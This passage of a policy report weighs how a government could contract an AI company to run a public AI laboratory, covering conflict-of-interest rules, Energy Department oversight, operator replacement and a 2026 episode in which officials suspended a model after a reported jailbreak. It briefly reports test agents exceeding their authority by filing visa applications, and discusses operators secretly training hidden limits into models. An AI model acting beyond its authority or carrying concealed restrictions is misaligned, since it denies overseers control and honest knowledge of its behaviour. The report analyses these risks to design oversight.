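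The usual remedy under the current regulation is to exclude the contractor from later bids. This works no matter how much information the company shares internally, because officials only have to check who is bidding. The exclusion must last for a fixed and reasonable period, and it covers only the system that the contractor worked on. In the regulation's example, a company that directs the design of a submarine's powerplant can't supply parts for the powerplant, but it can supply the fire-control equipment. A general AI model has no such clear boundary, because the same model might write code, search documents and plan deliveries. The contract would therefore have to name the purchases that the company couldn't bid on. Even then, the exclusion would affect only the company's federal sales.

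Divestiture, or selling one of the businesses, removes the conflict most completely. The Air Force faced a similar conflict in the 1950s after hiring the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to direct its ballistic missile program. Ramo-Wooldridge agreed not to make the missiles' hardware, but in 1958 it merged with a parts manufacturer to form the company later known as TRW. Competitors complained that TRW could see their confidential plans, and a congressional committee recommended a nonprofit replacement. In 1960 the Air Force gave much of the work to a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which still runs a federal research center.

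An AI company could spin off a team of testers in the same way. The Aerospace Corporation could remain useful because it supervised the companies that built the missiles. A spun-off AI group that had to train frontier models itself would need its own income and chips, and would start to fall behind as soon as it lost access to the parent company's work.

**A waiver** would leave the conflict in place and allow all the sharing to continue. The head of the agency, or a senior purchasing official with delegated authority, can waive the conflict rules in writing after setting out the extent of the conflict. Officials might be tempted to grant waivers often, because only a few companies could run a frontier laboratory. The draft would also let a contracting officer accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the expected benefit outweighed it. The purchasing overhaul as a whole gives more weight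 to officers' judgment, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). A waiver under Subpart 9.5 probably would not cover an FFRDC's separate duty to be free of conflicts, so the agency would also need permission to depart from that rule.

Competitors could challenge an award that ignored an obvious conflict, but under the draft they would need hard facts rather than suspicion. The draft also treats the experience a company gains from earlier government work as a natural advantage rather than an unfair one.

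### The best people, ideas and chips

The company could follow these conflict-of-interest rules and still run a mediocre laboratory. It could assign its second-best researchers there, save its most promising ideas for its products, and give product teams first use of scarce chips. These choices would not bias its advice or help it win a federal contract, so the rules barely cover them.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A government contract would be easier to enforce than a public promise, but managers at a company running a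 government laboratory would face the same pressure from product teams that want computing power.

Ordinary contract terms would stop some kinds of diversion. Laboratory contracts often name key staff whom the operator can't replace without approval. The operator also can't charge the government for work on its own products, or use government-owned chips for them without permission. These terms protect what the laboratory already has, but officials can't use them to make a company send its best people, and may not know who those people are.

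Ideas are even harder to track. Suppose a researcher at the laboratory thinks of a cheaper way to train a model. She is supposed to report inventions made under the contract, but she could say nothing and try the idea after returning to the parent company, where it might increase the value of her shares. It would be hard to show when she thought of it.

The performance fee gives the government little leverage because it is small next to the company's revenue. A more useful contract term would entitle the laboratory to every new commercial model within, say, 30 days of its release. If the company had put its best staff and ideas into the product, the laboratory would still get much of the benefit. Officials could also run the same tests on the laboratory's model and the commercial one, and require the company to explain any large gap. The government should reserve computing capacity for the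 laboratory by contract or buy its own chips, so that the laboratory would not have to ask the product teams for computing time.

### The case for keeping the businesses together

The strongest reason to tolerate these conflicts is that the company's commercial business makes it worth hiring. Customers pay for far more computing than Congress is likely to provide, and the company learns from their complaints where its models fail. Many researchers also want to work where the newest models are. If the government cut the laboratory off from the commercial business, it might get an independent operator whose knowledge steadily went out of date.

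The regulation already applies a version of this argument to development work. Agencies normally choose the firms that have done the most advanced work, and the regulation treats those firms' advantage in later production as "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair." This reasoning would apply fairly well to a laboratory that adapted a company's model for nuclear research. Officials would know that the company preferred its own model, because they would have hired the company for that model.

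The argument is much weaker for testing and advice. Testers need access to the newest models, but they don't need to work for a company that sells them. The Sandia National Laboratories history says contractors' employees can be "honest brokers" because they are largely insulated from political pressure. That independence is valuable, but it doesn't protect them from commercial pressure when their employer sells the product they are judging.

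The Federation of American Scientists also argues that companies' proprietary agendas limit what many senior researchers can study and publish, and that some have looked for university jobs despite much lower pay. A testing laboratory with no product to sell could give them more freedom. The government could hire an AI company to adapt and run models, and assign testing to the Commerce Department's existing center or a new independent one. That center should also test the models the company runs for the government, since the company would have a reason to defend its own work.

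## Who would give the orders: government direction and operator autonomy

Officials can tolerate some conflicts of interest if they can direct the operator's work and notice when it ignores them. The Energy Department has tried to do this for decades, on the principle that the government decides what a laboratory should do and the operator decides how. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) reviewed all 17 national laboratories for a commission that Congress ordered. They endorsed the principle but found that trust between the department and many of its laboratories had eroded. The principle would be harder to apply to an AI laboratory, because many choices about how to train a model also determine what it will do and for whom.

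### How the Energy Department steers a laboratory

Congress gives money to DOE's program offices, and those offices choose which projects to pay for at each laboratory. The operator proposes work, usually in a yearly plan, but it can't spend the department's money on a project until an office has authorised it.

The department also agrees on a performance plan with the operator each year. At the science laboratories, officials grade the operator against eight goals, including research results, leadership, safety and security. The grades determine how much of the performance fee the operator earns.

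The department exercises much of its detailed control through orders, which are internal rules on matters such as cybersecurity, construction and accident reporting. Each operating contract lists the orders that apply, and the department can add to the list. Federal employees in a site office at the laboratory check that the operator follows the orders, and a contracting officer can give the operator binding instructions. The operator picks the laboratory's director, but the department has to approve the choice.

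Laboratory directors can spend a small share of the budget on ideas from their staff, with much lighter federal review. Glauthier and colleagues wanted Congress to restore a limit of 6% on this share, which would be $300 million at the $5 billion AI laboratory described earlier. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, this money, meant for small experiments, could pay for training an industry-scale model from scratch. An agency that wanted to decide which models the laboratory trained would have to cap the size of training runs funded this way, as well as the total spent.

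### What the reviews found

Most reviewers have concluded that the Department of Energy (DOE) keeps taking over decisions about how the laboratories do their work. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, found that DOE and Congress managed the laboratories in far too much detail. It proposed handing the laboratories to a nonprofit corporation that would run them with federal money and much less federal supervision. The government didn't adopt the idea.

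Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led a panel on the nuclear weapons program that reported in November 2014. According to a National Academies summary, the panel found five problems, including overlapping headquarters staffs and bad relations with the operators, which encouraged "burdensome transactional oversight", meaning that officials checked individual actions instead of results. Mies said that unclear responsibility for risk and the way the government paid operators encouraged officials to check compliance in detail, according to the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication.

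The 2015 commission visited every laboratory and reviewed more than 50 earlier reports, which had made similar criticisms and recommendations without producing comprehensive change. It wanted a yearly operating plan that gave each laboratory clear authority in exchange for openness and good results. The department would give more freedom to laboratories that earned its trust and keep closer control of the others. It would also put one office in charge of requests for data, cut duplicate assessments, and often let laboratories move money after notifying it instead of waiting for approval.

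The cost of the extra oversight is hard to estimate. Glauthier and colleagues found that overhead rates at the science and applied energy laboratories were comparable to those that universities negotiate with the government. Extremely expensive audits and paperwork would probably raise those rates, but overhead doesn't capture projects that start late or the hours researchers spend answering officials. Augustine also sat on the 2015 commission, so the two reviews were not independent of each other. He had been an operator himself, running Martin Marietta when it took over Sandia.

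Reviewers have also come to oppose the yearly performance fee. Glauthier and colleagues recommended a fixed fee instead. An internal report at the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, later argued that annual award fees could put a contractor's profit in conflict with national security, according to Leone, in *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*. The report favored ten-year contracts, with a five-year base period and a five-year option. The fee would be minor for an AI company, so an agency would lose little by fixing it and relying on its right to intervene.

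The opposite complaint is that the department controls its contractors too little. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, rejected the commission's diagnosis in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* and thought its recommendations were unlikely to improve the most troubled laboratories.

A July 2012 break-in at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, supports the watchdog's view. Three peace activists cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that contractors had left security equipment unrepaired. Federal officials at the site knew this but thought they could no longer step in, because the department had decided to rely more on the contractors' own checks. The 2015 commissioners wanted the department to rely on such checks more, though they also said many laboratories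 had to improve them.

The government can also fail when its leaders lose interest in a laboratory's purpose, even if their staff still supervise its paperwork. Mies (2016) told Congress that nuclear weapons had become "orphans in both the Executive and Legislative branches" after the Cold War. A public AI laboratory would have this problem from the start if Congress funded it before deciding whether it should test models, do science or compete with the companies.

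Since 2025 the department has loosened some of its rules, particularly for building projects. It has also used the Genesis Mission to tell the laboratories more firmly what to work on. Both changes fit the old principle, but neither settles what officials should control inside an AI project.

### Five decisions about a model

| Decision | What the government could settle | What the operator could settle | Why the two overlap |
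|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Purpose, budget and maximum size | Data and training methods | Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do |
| Pause a run | The dangers that require a pause | How to test for them | The testers largely decide whether anyone sees the danger |
| Release a model | Who may use it | Safeguards and technical delivery | Strict safeguards also block legitimate users |
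| Limit its uses | Legal and policy limits | Training and filters that enforce them | Training can add limits that officials never chose |
| Copy the weights | Who may hold a copy | Secure transfer and storage | Nobody can be sure of getting every copy back |

A yearly plan could cover the start of a training run, since the government would be paying for the run, but decisions to pause one would have to be made much faster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute includes efficiency gains as well as extra chips.

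In 2025 OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at each sixfold increase. If a laboratory increased its effective compute 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. An operator that chose the threshold would therefore also decide how often the government gets a chance to stop scaling.

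The same proposal cites a precedent for urgent warnings, a system called CRITIC that the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A site office that mostly checks compliance with departmental orders wouldn't be much use for passing on such warnings. It would need staff who understood the test results and could reach someone with the power to act on them.

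The division between "what" and "how" fails most often on safety. Companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block risky requests. Making a classifier stricter is a technical adjustment, but it may also stop a hospital's security team from using the AI to find flaws in its own software. If officials leave the setting to the operator, the operator decides who gets help. To choose it themselves, officials would need to know how many harmless requests each setting would block, and only the operator may have those figures.

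The division would work better if officials set limits on both kinds of error. For example, they could tell the operator to block at least 99% of a defined set of dangerous requests and no more than 2% of ordinary ones. The operator could then choose any method that met both limits, and would have to go back to the government if none did. Officials would still have to write the list of dangerous requests, and someone other than the operator should test whether the method meets the limits.

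### The Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026 the government forced a frontier company to withdraw a model, though it had no settled procedure for this. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

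Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

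Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

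The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (The Next Web (2026)). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic may have refused because it thought the evidence was weak.

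The later tests mostly favour Anthropic on the technical point, though the company ran them itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the models the company tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it.

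But officials also worried about who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A government that owned the weights could have approved each user itself.

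The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside federal testers, and computing power for their research. Officials and Anthropic had negotiated over a safeguard's settings for about two and a half weeks, with no agreed rule about who would make the final decision.

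Amazon had several interests in the outcome, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models, and makes models of its own. There is no good evidence that it wanted to hurt Anthropic. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, and Amazon's own cloud customers lost access to Fable 5 too. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers will become "quasi-regulators", because they can see how models behave and officials listen to them.

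A cloud company that hosted a public laboratory could give officials useful warnings about the operator. But officials shouldn't have to rely on warnings from whoever can reach a cabinet secretary. The contract could name an official to receive these warnings, require that the operator get the evidence at once, and have government testers try to repeat the finding within two days. In an emergency, officials could order a pause first and run the tests during it.

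### When agents go beyond their instructions

In the summer of 2026, companies also found that their own systems could exceed the authority they were given. Several incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Some of these incidents affected government or private websites. In one case, agents that Anthropic was testing sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to MeriTalk (2026).

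Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the developer is responsible when its product breaks into a website, and he wants companies to report incidents quickly. DOE already requires its contractors to report accidents and near misses, so an AI laboratory could report an agent's unauthorised action the same way.

At a government-owned laboratory, it would be harder to decide who was responsible for a model breaking into the website. The government might own the weights and the chips, the operator's staff would have trained the model, and an official might have approved the task. An operator would probably ask the government to cover the damage, as AT&T did at Sandia. The government could agree to pay outsiders for accidents, but make the operator bear some of the cost if it had skipped agreed tests or ignored warnings.

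These incidents also complicate giving orders, because an operator could accept an instruction in good faith and still run agents that didn't follow it. Officials would need to know that the operator could find and shut down every agent in the laboratory. They could test this a few times a year by ordering a full shutdown without warning and timing it.

### Would the operator stop?

The events of June suggest that a frontier company will argue with a request but obey a legal order. Anthropic resisted for most of a day, then shut both models down within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Both companies had strong reasons to keep officials happy because they were preparing to go public. Bove (2026),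 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off a company's models.

An operating contract would give the government a clearer power than it had in June. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because the export rules were not written for publicly available AI systems. In a government laboratory, the contracting officer could use the standard stop-work clause, which lets the government halt work for up to 90 days by written order.

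The operator might not lose much by obeying an order to pause, because the government would pay for the idle time if it owned the chips. At the $53 billion site described earlier, with $37 billion of equipment that lasts five years, a pause would waste about $20 million of the equipment's value a day. The staff could save the half-trained model and continue later.

Trouble is more likely if the laboratory and the parent company use the same model. If the laboratory's staff found that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, an order to stop work in the laboratory would not affect the copies the parent was selling. The government would need a separate legal power to stop those sales. The staff would also know, when deciding how thoroughly to test for this danger, that a bad result could cost the parent far more than its fee for running the laboratory. An operator is much more likely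 to test too lightly, or to call a result inconclusive, than to defy a written order.

The government would also be in a stronger position if it controlled the machines. Federal staff could stop a training run themselves at a government site, but they might have to ask the company to do it if the machines were in an enclave inside the company's data center. This is a good reason for the government to own the site, or at least to control the system that assigns work to the chips, even though the weights are worth more.

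### Should the operator be able to refuse?

Officials can also give bad orders. A president could tell a public laboratory to build tools for spying on political opponents, and an operator that had to obey would be a weak safeguard. As described earlier, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows that a company will sometimes accept large losses to keep a promise about how its technology is used.

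Nobody elected the company running the laboratory, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is refusing an order on principle or to protect its products or reputation. A company that could refuse any order would decide which public policies the laboratory carried out, and that would defeat the purpose of government ownership. Elected officials also have a stronger claim than Anthropic or OpenAI to decide how much risk to accept in defending the country.

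The directors of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have a way to disagree with officials but no veto. Each year they report on whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable. The law requires the secretaries of energy and defense to send the reports to the president unchanged, though they can add comments. An AI laboratory's director could report on each major model in the same way, with copies to Congress, so that officials could overrule the director but couldn't hide a warning.

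The operator could have more power over some decisions than others, because some mistakes are harder to undo. A wrongly paused training run can start again, but a released model, or weights copied to another agency, may be impossible to recall. It would therefore make sense to let either the government or the operator order a short pause, but require both to agree before anyone releases a model or copies its weights outside the laboratory. This second rule would protect the public from a careless operator and from an official who wanted a private copy.

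Under this arrangement, an operator could use repeated pauses to delay military work it disliked, and a government could use them to punish an operator it disliked. In June, after its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to wonder whether the government was doing so. Either side's pause should therefore end after perhaps two weeks unless an independent body extends it. The same body could settle disputes when the operator refuses to allow a copy the government needs, such as a backup or a transfer to a new contractor.

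*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes something similar, a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions. Congress would have to give the board its authority by law, and even then the board would do little to stop a president who could dismiss its members. Congress could also write the most important prohibitions into the law that created the laboratory. An operator that refused a forbidden order would then be following the law instead of its own policy, and its staff could report the order to the inspector general.

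A company could also secretly refuse work it disliked by training a model to avoid it. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts worried about this kind of influence. Hidden limits would stay in the weights after the operator had left, and officials might discover them only when the model failed at a task. The contract should require the operator to list every limit it trains into a model, and government testers should look for any it left out.

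## Whether the government could replace the operator

If an operator hides limits in a model or assigns its weaker researchers to the laboratory, the government's last resort is to hire another operator. Its other powers over a laboratory depend heavily on the threat of replacement. The government replaced Lockheed Martin at Sandia, but only after the laboratory's managers had tried for years to prevent it, using some of the government's own money.

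### Lockheed Martin's campaign to keep Sandia

Lockheed's contract to run Sandia, worth about $2.4 billion a year, was due to end in September 2012. By March 2009 managers at Sandia had formed a "Contract Strategy Team" to get it extended without competition, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014). They wanted a seven-year extension and the chance to earn another 12 years, which could have kept Lockheed at Sandia until 2031. If that failed, they planned to help Lockheed win the competition, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids.

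Three consultants who already worked for Sandia advised the team. One was the firm of Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress from New Mexico. According to notes of a meeting on 31 March, the firm suggested that Lockheed lobby Congress aggressively but "keep a low profile", and that New Mexico's members of Congress tell the energy secretary, Steven Chu, that they expected an extension. It also suggested that Lockheed look for sympathetic former colleagues of Chu's at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and speak to his "friends and family". The team then drew up a contact plan with Chu as the main target.

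Sandia paid Wilson's firm $226,378 under its consulting agreement. The department later recovered all of it because of problems with the invoices and the evidence that the firm had done the work. The other two agreements allowed payments of up to $25,000 and $300,000.

Senior managers from Sandia and Lockheed met the head of the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, on 3 September 2009. According to Sandia's notes, they agreed that a small joint team would work out terms for a contract extension. A senior Sandia official also argued for the extension to a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation. The government reimbursed the salaries of the laboratory employees who did much of this work.

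The managers had been careless about a known risk. In 2004 a Sandia lawyer had warned that neither the laboratory nor the NNSA could tolerate "even the suspicion" that Sandia was helping its parent compete at the government's expense. But in May 2010 a Sandia official told colleagues that they could use operating money because no competition had opened yet. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the same official wrote that Sandia had paid for its 1998 and 2003 efforts to win extensions the same way.

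The inspector general concluded that the campaign appeared to have violated the Byrd Amendment, which bars using federal money to influence officials or members of Congress over a contract. The campaign also appeared to break the purchasing rules on lobbying costs and a contract term that barred Sandia's consultants from approaching officials to win business. The inspector general called the use of federal money to prevent competition "inexplicable and unjustified". Sandia replied that the rules for federal research centers encourage long relationships, and that it had only given officials information they needed.

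In August 2015 Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed subsidiary that held the contract, agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the case. According to the Justice Department's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015), the claims covered 2008 to 2012, and the company admitted no liability. Its spokeswoman said it had "acted too early and too independently". According to the Center for Public Integrity, the company planned to pay from performance fees it had already earned, and the settlement equalled 8% of the fees it received during the lobbying. The settlement was about 18% of the company's 2014 fee, which Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress* puts at $26 million.

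Lockheed ran the laboratory until 30 April 2017, because the NNSA extended the contract in steps while it prepared a competition. The extensions added four years and seven months, close to the five years Sandia had argued it deserved. The inspector general's findings don't show that the lobbying caused the delay. In December 2016 the NNSA chose a Honeywell subsidiary over several rivals, including Lockheed, and none protested, according to Defense Daily's *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award*.

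An AI company could run the same kind of campaign with its own money without breaking the Byrd Amendment, which covers only federal money. It might also have a stronger motive. The fee would hardly matter to OpenAI or Anthropic, but if either lost the contract, a direct competitor would probably take over the site and any staff who stayed.

Officials would also rely on the operator to tell them how disruptive replacing it would be. Sandia's team planned to argue that a competition would distract managers, cost a lot and lead bidders to expect higher fees. The Energy Department's own policy also describes competitions as slow, disruptive and costly, though the department still prefers them. An agency with an AI laboratory should pay someone with no stake in the contract to estimate the cost of changing operators, and should update the estimate every year or two.

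### Why Honeywell could take over in four months

The handover of Sandia from Lockheed to Honeywell took four months. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2018) put its cost at about $15.5 million, with no fee, which is 0.6% of the laboratory's expected annual cost of $2.6 billion. According to GovConWire, the new director came from Northrop Grumman, a member of Honeywell's team, and his deputy came from Honeywell. Nearly everything else the laboratory needed was already there and didn't belong to Lockheed.

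| What a new operator needs | Sandia in 2017 | An AI laboratory built on the operator's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Government property | Government property if it bought them, otherwise the landlord's |
| Staff | Most kept their jobs under the new employer | Those on assignment would probably go back to the parent company |
| Designs and records | The government's | Test data and records could be the government's; the original model and training code would be the company's |
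| Everyday tools | Mostly the laboratory's | Partly the parent company's internal software |
| Legal obligations | Passed to the new contractor | Could pass in the same way, except for licences that the old operator refused to transfer |

The AI laboratory has one advantage over Sandia in that the new operator could bring a finished model. Suppose OpenAI had fine-tuned its model on a weapons laboratory's classified data, and the government then gave the job to Google. Google wouldn't need OpenAI's model weights, because it could fine-tune Gemini on the same data. The government would need to own that data, the tests for judging whether the new model is good enough, and the software that connects the model to the laboratory's instruments and databases. If it owned all three, the change might take some months and cost a small fraction of what the original model did.

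The Pentagon gave itself about seven months to stop working with Anthropic, which was only a vendor, so replacing a laboratory's operator could well take longer.

A laboratory that trained its own frontier model would be much harder to transfer to a new operator. The government might own the weights, but the new operator would probably want to train the next model using its own methods. At the $53 billion site described earlier, the equipment loses about $20 million in value a day. If the change delayed training by six months, the government would lose about $3.7 billion of that value unless it found other work for the chips.

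The choice of chips could also exclude bidders. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. If Google set up the laboratory with its own chips, OpenAI would have to adapt its software before it could take over, and might not bid. The government should buy equipment that at least two possible operators already use, even if the first operator would prefer something else.

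Testing laboratories are the easiest to hand over to a new operator. The government could own the tests and results from the start, and the testers would be using other companies' models anyway.

### How many companies could take the job

Five American companies train general models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If the operator had to bring a frontier model, a competition could attract at most these five, and some would drop out. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, conflict-of-interest rules might rule out others, and some companies wouldn't want to move researchers for such a small fee. Six firms bid to run Sandia in 1993, when bidders had to be good at managing engineers but didn't need to have built a nuclear weapon.

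The leading companies' models are close in quality. On 7 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, with scores of 53. By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 58. xAI claimed that its Grok 4.6, released in August, matched a model Anthropic had released in June, which would put xAI about two months behind. If these positions hold, the government could switch between the top companies without losing much quality.

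The government could do some work without a company by using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the best of these were further behind. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, about 12 points below Opus 5.5. The comparison it cited gave two other Chinese models 45 and 44. The leaders' score rose by five points in September alone, so the gap may equal only months of progress, though one month is a poor basis for a trend.

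Officials would hesitate to put a Chinese model into a weapons laboratory, because a developer can train a model to behave in ways that testers don't find. Meta released an open-weight model in August, so there are American alternatives. A government with its own chips could keep one running as a fallback. It would be worse than the operator's model, but good enough to search documents or help with ordinary programming while officials looked for a new operator.

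The index measures finished models, but an operator also has to build the next one, and having an open-weight model doesn't give the government the team that made it. If the laboratory is meant to stay at the frontier, only the five companies are realistic candidates, and a single merger or bankruptcy would reduce them to four.

### When Britain took its laboratory back

A government that can't find a better operator may be able to run the laboratory itself. Britain did this with the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Contractors had run AWE since 1993 on sites owned by the Ministry of Defence. By 2020 the operator was a consortium owned by Lockheed Martin (51%), Serco (24.5%) and Jacobs (24.5%), and its contract was due to run until 2025.

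On 2 November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the ministry would end the arrangement early, citing agility and value for money. The ministry took over eight months later, on 1 July 2021. The consortium's record probably counted against it too. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, had reported that a new warhead assembly plant was about six years late and more than £1 billion over its original budget.

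The takeover was simple because a separate company, AWE plc, employed the staff and held the nuclear site licence. The consortium owned AWE plc's shares during the contract, and the ministry owned them afterward, so employees kept the same employer and didn't have to join the civil service. The change removed the consortium's profit and its managers' influence, but it didn't by itself fix the building projects. The ministry also lost the option of blaming or dismissing a contractor.

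Lockheed and its partners had supplied management, and the state owned the warhead designs, so the companies couldn't take away anything the laboratory needed to keep working. An AI laboratory could easily copy the legal structure. But if the laboratory ran on a model licensed from its parent, the government would get a company of skilled people and a licence that the parent might refuse to renew. Britain's method would work for an AI laboratory that owned its model, or that had a permanent licence and staff willing to stay.

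### What the contract could arrange in advance

A short contract term makes the operator keep earning the contract, but the government can give up that safeguard. Honeywell's contract at Sandia had a five-year base period and five one-year options. NNSA (2022) exercised all five at once, which gave up the yearly decision the options were meant to provide. It has since extended the contract by up to ten years, to April 2037, without seeking other offers, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion. If Honeywell stays to the end, the government will have held two competitions for Sandia in 88 years.

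The NNSA has practical reasons to compete its contracts less often. Six of its eight operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, and NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* explains that competing several at once takes up officials' time and makes it hard for bidders to find enough good managers. The agency now aims to compete one contract every other year, so each would come up about once in 16 years. It was still judging rival proposals for its Savannah River site in August 2026, but an operator that does tolerably well can expect to stay.

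A competition is also slow. The last one for Sandia took two years, from the NNSA's notice in May 2015 to Honeywell's takeover in May 2017. If an AI laboratory's contract lasted only two years, the government would have to start looking for the next operator as soon as the first one arrived. An operator with so short a contract would have little reason to send its best people or share its methods. A five-year contract, with a competitor already paid to work in the laboratory, would put more pressure on the operator than a two-year contract that officials always renewed.

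Escrow deals with the risk that an operator leaves and takes its technology. The company deposits its code and weights with a third party, which hands them to the government if an agreed event happens, such as the company's bankruptcy or its refusal to keep running the laboratory. The company would have to update the deposit with every new version, and someone would have to check that it worked without the parent company's internal software. The company could also dispute whether the event had happened and ask a court to delay the handover, and the model could go out of date in the meantime.

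The bigger difficulty is who may use the deposit. OpenAI would be unlikely to agree to let Google have its training code, so it would probably insist that only federal employees could open the deposit, and they might not know how to use the code. A smaller deposit, containing only the laboratory's version of the model and the code for running and fine-tuning it, would be easier to negotiate. It would let the government keep the existing system running for perhaps a year, which is long enough to install another company's model. Escrow probably can't achieve more than that.

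Staff could work for a separate laboratory company from the start, as they did at Sandia and AWE, so that replacing the operator would mean changing the company's shareholders. The company would keep its pension plan, security clearances and organisation, but staff could still resign. Retention payments would help. Paying 200 researchers $1 million each to stay through a handover would cost $200 million, or 4% of the laboratory's $5 billion yearly budget.

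However, the new owner would gain at the old owner's expense. If Anthropic's researchers moved into the laboratory company and Google later took it over, people who knew how Anthropic trains Claude would be working for Google. Anthropic would foresee this and might withhold its most valuable methods from the laboratory, or keep its researchers on its own payroll and lend them for short periods. Withholding methods would make the laboratory worse, and lending researchers would make the operator harder to replace. The government could promise that a new owner wouldn't use the old one's methods outside the laboratory, but it would struggle to enforce that.

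A second supplier would give the government an immediate alternative to the operator. The laboratory could run another company's model on a tenth of its work, which would cost about $500 million a year if it took the same share of the $5 billion budget. Staff would learn to use both models, and the laboratory would find out early which of its tools worked with only one. Officials could also compare the two companies' results, and would learn more about the operator that way than from its own reports.

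The second company would have to be independent of the first. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor in designing nuclear weapons. The two teams could check each other's work, but the University of California ran both laboratories until 2006, so the government had no second operator.

Even an independent supplier might not be ready to take over the laboratory. A company that provided a model for a tenth of the work wouldn't have run the site, managed the staff or handled the most secret data. The operator and the supplier might also refuse the same use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both set limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. And if each company knew it was the government's only alternative to the other, both could ask for better terms.

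## Several companies running one laboratory together

The government could hire several companies through a joint company that they own, instead of choosing one and keeping another in reserve. Los Alamos has worked this way since 2006 and Livermore since 2007. The joint company holds the operating contract, and its owners supply senior managers, specialists and a financial guarantee.

### How the parents share control

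The Energy Department required this structure when it put the two laboratories out to bid. Each bidder had to create a separate entity to be the contractor, according to The Regents of the University of California's *Oversight of the DOE Laboratories* (2006).

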